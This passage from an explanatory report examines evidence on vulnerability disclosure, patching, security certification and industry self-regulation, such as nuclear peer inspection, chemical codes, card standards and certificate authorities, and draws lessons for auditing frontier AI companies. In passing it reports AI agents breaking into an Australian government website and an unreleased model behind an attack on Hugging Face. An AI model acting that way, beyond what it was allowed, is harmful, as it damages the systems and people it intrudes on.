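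An experiment gives better evidence that warnings speed up repair. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large share of websites used. Three weeks later, Durumeric, Li and colleagues emailed a random half of the operators whose machines were still vulnerable (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). In just over a week, 39.5% of that group patched, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet received an email. Because the emailed group was chosen at random, the difference is an effect of the warning. But about three-fifths of the operators who were warned had still not patched, even though the flaw was well known.

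Many organisations still need help with the basics of receiving vulnerability reports. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands published guidance on setting up disclosure programmes, according to *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026).

### Paying strangers to find flaws

A bug bounty is a payment from a company to an outsider who reports a vulnerability in its products. Netscape offered one in 1995, and many large software companies now do the same.

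Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of payments for reporting vulnerabilities in two web browsers in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 vulnerabilities in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These made up roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities each company patched over the period. Each programme cost about as much as employing one more security researcher, so the companies got good value.

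Although flaws can be found cheaply, removing a few hundred barely hinders an attacker if the program has an almost endless supply of them. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined whether that supply shrinks by following the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. Reports of vulnerabilities in its original code became rarer over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. The decline was slow, and half of those vulnerabilities had survived for at least 2.6 years.

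A bounty also prevents an attack only if it uncovers a flaw that an attacker already has or would have found. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 secret attack tools and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. Someone with a good collection of flaws therefore loses few of them to bounty hunters in any one year. Bounty hunters probably do more to stop ordinary criminals, who look for flaws that are easier to find.

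Larger payments would do little to change this. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) found, using data from the bounty company HackerOne, that a 10% higher reward attracts only 1% to 2% more valid reports. Small companies can therefore benefit without matching Google's rewards.

### Patches that install themselves

A patch protects only the people who install it. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs on 8.4 million computers. By the time a working attack appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Patches reached users significantly faster when programs had automatic updates. Some of that difference may arise because better-run companies are more likely to offer automatic updates, but these updates also have the obvious advantage of not depending on users to install them.

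Software makers pay for automatic updates and for secure development, which means preventing flaws while writing code. Microsoft invested heavily in both after internet worms hit its products in the early 2000s.

Google's Android team provides the clearest measurement. Languages such as C and C++ let a faulty program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. From about 2019 the team wrote more and more of its new code in languages that prevent this, and left most of the old code in place. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, but the drop is hard to explain without the change of language.

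Android is also a small example of the gradual replacement that Peterson and colleagues proposed for all software. It worked there partly because one company controlled the code and paid for the change.

### The flaws that agencies must fix

Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities, so a defender who knows which ones they use can fix those first. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of vulnerabilities that evidence showed had been used in real attacks. It also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline, which at first was usually two weeks for recent flaws. Agencies pay for this work from their own budgets. Other organizations can use the list, but CISA cannot require them to fix the flaws on it.

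Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for weaknesses, examined more than a million organisations in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024). The median repair time was 174 days for vulnerabilities in the catalog and 621 days for others. The catalog may not have caused that gap, because it lists vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and defenders would probably hurry to fix those anyway.

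Comparing organisations that face the same listed flaws is more informative. Federal agencies, which are required to meet the deadlines, were 56% more likely to do so than other organisations. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference, but this is reasonable evidence that it helped.

Organisations still fix vulnerabilities more slowly than attackers start looking for them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of their listed vulnerabilities. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for a listed vulnerability within five days of its publication.

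### Whether careful organisations suffer less

Faster patching should lead to fewer break-ins, but evidence about break-ins is weaker than evidence about patches. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that adopt five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that one control, asking users for a second proof of identity, cut the risk of a stolen account by more than 99%.

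Neither figure comes from an experiment. Organisations that seek a certificate and people who turn on extra login checks are probably more careful in general, which would make the controls look more effective than they are.

The bias can also run the other way. In their review of this research, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) showed how simple comparisons can link more security spending, or even more updating, with more break-ins. A bank spends heavily on security because thieves want to rob it, and it notices attacks that a careless company would miss. Once studies account for how exposed and attractive a target is, better security goes with fewer break-ins.

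Tests of the controls themselves support this. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) found that the Cyber Essentials controls worked well in smaller British companies against remote attacks that used ready-made tools. The controls do less against a patient government spy. The 92% figure may well exaggerate their effect, but they very probably have some.

### Three failures that remained

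Log4j is a free component that keeps a record of what a program is doing. Developers built it into an enormous number of products, while a few volunteers, mostly unpaid, maintained it. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately warned them of a flaw, later called Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a machine by getting it to record a certain line of text. Details leaked on 9 December as the volunteers were finishing their first patch, which turned out to be incomplete.

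Many organisations then struggled to find out which of their products contained Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode still found Log4Shell in 2.8% of about 38,000 applications.

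The Log4Shell vulnerability fits Varian's account of free riding. Companies worth billions of dollars depended on Log4j, and each could leave its upkeep to somebody else. Having thousands of separate defenders did not help much, because they had all built the same flaw into their systems.

The SolarWinds attack put at risk the customers who followed good practice by installing software updates. SolarWinds sold software for managing large networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the company and put a secret entrance in updates that it sent out from March 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers' computers trusted them. As many as 18,000 customers installed a tampered version. The attackers then chose about 100 companies and nine federal agencies for deeper break-ins.

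The intruders went unnoticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network and traced it to the update. FireEye made this public, so defenders everywhere could look for the same signs. Independent defence worked, but about nine months late. The affected organisations could remove the intruders but not recover the stolen information.

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for intruders and needs frequent updates about new threats. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the crashed machines could not download a correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

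CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed under 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many of them did important work, since organisations that provide essential services are more likely to buy this kind of protection. The defensive tool had become a common cause of failure. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, but the remaining 99% would have waited longer for protection against new attacks. Automatic updates always involve this trade-off, because sending them out faster protects machines sooner but also spreads mistakes more quickly.

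### The programme everyone depends on

The CVE programme came close to another common-cause failure in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire and that it would stop adding vulnerabilities after 16 April. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE's Yosry Barsoum, who expected a lapse to harm national vulnerability databases, security products and emergency response. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reported that CISA then extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months.

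Matt Hartman, then a senior CISA official, said the cause was contract administration, not a lack of money. That is only mildly reassuring, since an administrative problem at one agency nearly stopped a service that defenders use worldwide.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract to remove its expiry date, and that the programme seems to have a protected line in CISA's budget. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June proposal that would have written CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

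A protected budget still leaves the CVE programme with one funder. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes replacing the programme with a global catalogue that several governments, companies and charities would pay for and help to run. More funders would make a sudden collapse less likely, but might also slow decisions. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, who sits on the CVE board, already complains that it takes "forever" to get anything done, according to IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026).

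The more urgent problem is the number of new vulnerabilities, which has grown partly because AI has made them easier to find. More than 67,000 new entries had appeared in 2026 by 18 September, and SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) cited a forecast of about 96,000 for the year. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. On these figures, the programme published about 260 vulnerabilities a day until mid-September and about 540 a day over the next two months.

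The services built on the list have already had to cut back. NIST used to add details such as severity scores and affected products to every entry. Its analysts did this for nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had risen by 263% since 2020, and in April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would focus on the most important vulnerabilities. It still prioritizes the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. For most of the others, users have to request an analysis or do it themselves, which is easier for large companies than for small ones.

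CISA published a plan in September to make CVE entries more accurate and complete. Better entries would help defenders decide what to fix first, but Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber notes in IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) that they would not reduce anyone's backlog of patches.

### Why security ratings disappointed

Patching would matter less if products were secure when sold. Governments tried for decades to achieve this by testing and rating products in advance. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* includes a history of these efforts by the lawyer Stewart Baker. He thinks setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success".

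The effort began in the late 1960s, when several people could use one computer at the same time and the US Defense Department wanted to stop those without a security clearance from reading secrets. In 1983 it published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for grading products from D (minimal protection) to A1 (verified design). Government experts often spent two or three years examining each product, while its maker supplied the staff and documents they needed.

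*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how officials expected vendors to earn a modest grade, C2, and then build more secure products as demand grew, but the demand never came. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached grade B2 or higher, and Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product that year for lack of buyers. The government shifted its focus to C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed only 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products.

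Makers also found it hard to predict what the evaluators would accept. An early draft of the criteria named an IBM security product as an example of grade C2, but evaluators gave it the lower grade C1. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not clearly require at the lower grades. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own developers did not use.

Even a good grade was a poor guide to how well a product would resist attack. When independent researchers began publishing large numbers of flaws in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than the rest. Evaluators had checked that products had the required security features, but an attacker could often get in through a programming mistake elsewhere.

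The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999 and had many of the same problems. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Wesley Higaki, who ran certification at the security company Symantec, said, "We're just going through the motions." In 2014 the American part of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

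According to Shostack's *Common Criteria*, the scheme's American director, Jean Schaffer, said that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products, which is a real benefit. But Schaffer also said that every product had passed. If makers fixed whatever the testers found, the perfect pass rate might be deserved, but it did not help buyers choose between products.

Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later led secure development at Microsoft. He accepts that the book's ratings encouraged makers to add basic features such as access controls, although they might have done so anyway. Overall, he concludes that the costs of the ratings outweighed the benefits.

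Baker points out in his history that early choices in a testing scheme reflect the time when they were made and are hard to undo. The Orange Book, for example, was designed for shared military computers just before personal computers and the internet took over. In the planned audits of AI companies, an auditor could similarly confirm that a company has every control on a list without learning whether those controls would stop a new kind of attack or a model that misbehaves in a new way.

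Patching has done better than advance certification because it does not require anyone to foresee every flaw, but it works only if people survive the first attack and have time to make repairs.

### Who gets the repairs

In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world and demand payment. Machines with the patch were safe. The worm disrupted at least 81 of the National Health Service's 236 trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry Cyber Attack and the NHS* (2017), and hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. All the infected NHS organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

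A security researcher largely stopped the worm on the first day by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. This was distributed defence at its best, since nobody had assigned him the job. His success also depended on luck, because a more careful attacker would have left out the check.

People who use a modern browser or phone get most of the benefits of shared defence without doing anything. The maker finds flaws, pays outsiders to find more and installs the patches automatically. A hospital with an old scanner may have to choose between running it with a known vulnerability and taking it out of service, and the manufacturer may no longer write patches. The financial interest that the Internet Governance Project relies on is also weaker in hospitals, because patients bear much of the harm when the computers fail.

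The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the group's. Shared defence has made repairs faster, especially where a software maker or government made the decision instead of the user. It has also helped to limit the damage, but the damage was limited partly because most organisations that lost the use of their computers to WannaCry or the faulty CrowdStrike update could eventually clean them, restore their files and start again.

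## Whether industries keep the standards they set themselves

The Orange Book and its successors rated products, whereas American nuclear operators, chemical makers, card networks and web browser makers have tried to police companies. One of these schemes probably made its industry much safer, while members of another polluted more than comparable outsiders. Frontier AI companies are now planning a similar scheme, so it matters why the results differed.

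### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged the reputation of every American company that owned a reactor. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that writes standards for running reactors and inspects its members against them. The political scientist Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the companies became more willing to cooperate because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care how the worst one behaved.

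The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO's methods because it wanted the oil industry to copy them. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data and two more on site, where they also watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5.

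INPO keeps these grades from the public but shares them with the industry's leaders. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The operators' mutual insurer also charges less for well-graded plants. It would probably drop a company that left INPO, though none has left.

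The most INPO can do to punish a member is suspend it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close, and INPO's authority has depended on that power. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections, but was not satisfied with the owner's response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

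Reactors became safer over the same decades. The oil spill commission reported far fewer emergency shutdowns a year, and a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in a part that INPO wrote, puts the industry's median capability factor, the share of its potential output that a plant can deliver, above 93%. It also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

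Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. Operators also had good commercial reasons to follow much of INPO's advice. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

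### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the lid until only a thin inner lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* calls it the near-failure of one of three barriers between the fuel and the environment. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, calls it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

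The corrosion had continued for several years, long enough for INPO to have inspected the plant more than once. In a confidential report afterwards, INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety, a problem that an inspector of safety culture is supposed to notice, and warned that other plants might have it too. Schaefer (2002) reported this in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* after someone leaked the document.

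The NRC missed it too. It had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections, and it announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's best performers on the same day it described the damage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*. David Lochbaum, who worked for that group, told Schaefer that the NRC had paid Davis-Besse little attention because other plants seemed to need it more. Both overseers, despite their different powers, had trusted a plant with a good record, so they were less independent than they looked and less useful as separate layers of defence.

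INPO responded in 2003 with specialist visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind. In 2026 no reactors were in the three worst of the NRC's five performance categories. This is encouraging, but Davis-Besse had also had a good rating.

INPO also faces a new problem with companies that have never run a reactor. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. The NRC's chairman has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC relies on INPO and new companies don't join, the least experienced operators could get the least supervision.

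### Chemical companies that joined and kept polluting

In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States a few years later. Members of the American trade association had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning, and they assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it is not known to have done so in the programme's first decade.

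King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used the federal register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 chemical plants, owned by some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the norm for plants of its size and type. Members were dirtier than average when they joined. They then improved no faster than other companies, and on some measures more slowly.

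This comparison could mislead if companies joined because they expected trouble. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase was equal to between three and four years of that decline.

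A likely reason is that members shared the programme's good name whether or not they followed its codes. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding along with adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide benefit most from a respectable label.

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The codes, the lack of outside checks and the period were the same. Perhaps the results differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, with little publicity. If so, AI companies may keep voluntary standards better for failures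 that would hurt them, such as the theft of a model, than for failures that would mostly harm other people.

The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme included outside verification. The studies cover the period before those changes, so they are evidence about self-regulation without independent checks, not about the programme today.

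### Card security by contract

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require every business that handles their cards to follow a common standard with 12 security requirements. They enforce it through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. The last resort is to withdraw the shop's right to take cards, which few shops could survive.

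The penalty is severe, but millions of businesses take cards and nobody can inspect them all. The largest hire an outside assessor every year, while smaller ones fill in a questionnaire and many also pay for an automatic scan of their website. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested these scans by building a shopping site with 35 deliberate flaws. None of the six scanners they tried fully followed the official scanning rules, and some certified the site despite serious flaws. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

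Passing an annual assessment also does not mean a business stays secure. Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined were still fully compliant between assessments in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. Heartland, a company that processed card payments, was certified as compliant when thieves stole details of about 130 million cards in 2008. Visa took Heartland off the approved list after the theft.

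The networks had more success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop that could not read chip cards, the shop generally bore the loss. Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had switched to chips. Thieves moved some of their fraud online, so total fraud fell by less. But the networks didn't need an assessor to find out whether a terminal could read chips.

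### Browsers that can exclude an issuer

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser accepts only those from issuers on its maker's list. Almost any issuer on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so one careless issuer endangers everybody, which makes this a clear example of Varian's weakest link.

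In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and created more than 500 false ones. Someone used one of them to spy on the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits, and it knew about the break-in for more than a month before the public did. Once a user in Iran exposed the false certificate, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days. It went bankrupt the following month.

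Browsers have also excluded large issuers. In 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec, one of the biggest, had failed to supervise partners that issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated. Google's Chrome browser withdrew its trust in stages, giving websites until October 2018 to find another issuer, and Symantec sold its certificate business. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, which had broken rules for years, but would keep accepting existing ones. Gradual penalties are easier to impose because they don't immediately disrupt thousands of websites that did nothing wrong.

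Inspection has improved too. Since 2018 Chrome has accepted new certificates only if they appear in public logs, where anyone can look for mistakes. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) examined 240 million certificates and found technical errors in only 0.02% of those issued in 2017, a far smaller share than in 2012. The low rate was mostly due to a few large issuers, and many small ones still made frequent mistakes. These errors are much less serious than a false certificate. The arrangement gives browser makers a lot of power, and because Google also issues certificates, rivals that it excludes can fairly question who oversees it.

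### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Members | Who inspects | Penalty in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 22 utilities | Permanent staff and other operators | Peer pressure, dearer insurance and a regulator that can close plants | Much safer plants, with one very serious near miss |
| Responsible Care, early years | Between 100 and 200 companies | The companies themselves | None | Fewer accidents, more pollution |
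| Payment-card rules | Millions of businesses | Paid assessors, scans and questionnaires | Fines, often after a theft | Patchy compliance |
| Web certificates | Dozens of issuers | Paid auditors and anyone who reads the logs | Exclusion from browsers | Few errors, with occasional serious failures |

A shared reputation gives companies a reason to write a standard but doesn't make them keep it. Bhopal damaged the reputation of all chemical makers, but each could still leave the work of repairing it to the others. The nuclear operators in INPO could do that less easily because there were few of them and their chief executives heard one another's grades.

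Evidence from the older industries that Mitch and colleagues studied most clearly supports inspection. American hospitals and insurers at first assessed their own protection of health records. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also vouched for their own computer security until a 2019 audit found that some had no second login check. Many now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

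The likelihood of a penalty matters at least as much as its size. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a company $20 million, that inspectors catch half of such lapses, and that the penalty is $100 million. If the enforcer penalises every lapse that inspectors catch, the expected penalty is $50 million, which is more than the company saves. If the enforcer penalises only one in ten of them, the expected penalty is $5 million, and the company profits by skipping the safeguard. Doubling the penalty would raise that to only $10 million, and might make the enforcer even more reluctant to act.

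After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, electric utilities formed a council that ran voluntary reliability standards for decades. The council had no usable penalty, and some companies did not fully follow the standards. It asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

The remaining possibility is pressure from outside the industry. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. Such pressure tends to fade. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, oil companies promised large sums for research on cleaning up spills, but the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that they soon forgot those promises "as memories dimmed". The commission also describes a voluntary programme, begun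 in 2004, in which the financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

A regulator can keep up the pressure only if it stays capable. Mitch and colleagues report that the agency enforcing health-record rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The government did not update the cybersecurity guidance for its chemical plant security rules for more than a decade, and the law behind those rules expired in 2023. The case studies therefore support inspection and usable penalties more strongly than any one kind of overseer, and they provide less evidence about shared reputation.

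### What AI companies have promised and done

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. Their promises included letting outsiders test their models and protecting the models' parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate each company on the eight commitments, based on what it had publicly shown it was doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting parameters was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

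A company that scores zero may still be protecting its models and may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise.

The companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks, make more specific promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could do much better by copying their rivals, since one that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%.

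All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept. Without a stated limit, nobody can check whether the residual risk is within it. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes a broken promise hard to identify. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

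The scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. A company with a vague policy might be careful in practice. A young industry would probably also score poorly against standards that other industries took decades to develop.

More worryingly, some commitments have become weaker. Several companies now judge risk partly by what their competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic did later postpone training a model, so it was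 still willing to wait. But commitments that depend on rivals' behaviour can lapse when rivals drop their safeguards, which is when the public most needs them.

### What a meaningful audit needs

The White House accord requires its signatories to hire external auditors, but an audit can range from reading a company's documents to examining its models and questioning its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a thorough audit would involve.

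An auditor would need access to non-public information, including the model's internals, how the company trained it, how the company allocates its computing power, and records of safety decisions. The auditor should also be able to interview employees. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because an audit limited to released products would have missed the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

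Independence is harder, because companies usually pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. Another remedy is INPO's arrangement, in which members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have, and INPO assigns the inspectors, so no plant can choose an easy one. INPO also matches industry salaries, which helps it hire people who understand reactors as well as the operators do.

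The US Navy is a precedent for independence within an organisation. It lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. It then took safety decisions away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Those managers may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that they comply. By the time of the oil spill commission's report in 2011, the Navy had not lost any submarine certified under this system, though other improvements must have helped. An AI company could separate these roles in the same way without waiting for an industry body.

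Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Because only level 4 would let an auditor rule out serious deception, an audit today can catch a company's careless mistakes more reliably than problems it deliberately hides.

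Audits also go out of date. Corrosion takes years to eat through a reactor lid, yet INPO could still miss it between visits. An AI company can change a model within days, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring between full audits, fresh reviews after major releases or incidents, and conclusions that expire when the facts behind them change. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, which might benefit from more auditing. Their proposals are therefore worth checking against other industries, and the experience with card scanners supports their worry that audits could become box-ticking.

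### Which conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI has few leading companies, and they partly share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, Australia announced rules for the whole industry. But electric utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and lost little by lending one another engineers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets and competition law to make an INPO for oil harder to build, and AI has both problems. AI technology also changes faster than reactors did. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that such differences can help show which policies are unlikely to transfer.

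The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also have to stay separate from its founders' political work. INPO does not lobby. The oil spill commission warned that the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry, was unsuited to policing it, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

Regular independent inspection does not exist yet, and even good first audits under the accord would probably reach only level 1 or 2.

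AI also has no equivalent of the browser makers, who can exclude a careless company and have little to lose by doing so. The firms that rent out computing power could refuse to serve a developer, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in leading developers and build their own models. Insurers could demand good audits, as the nuclear insurer does, if they were more willing to cover AI. For now, the only credible penalties come from governments. The European Union can restrict a model's sale, and the US government showed in June that it would act against a model, though it has no clear rules about when it would do so.

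AI companies now face strong outside pressure from lawsuits, bills in Congress and a likely European investigation, much of which followed the incidents of 2026. The nuclear industry kept its standards long after public attention to Three Mile Island had faded, because its own inspectors kept returning and the NRC could still close a plant. AI companies have not set up similar inspections, and US law does not yet provide for a comparable regulator.

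## Whether sharing incidents and warnings prevents later ones

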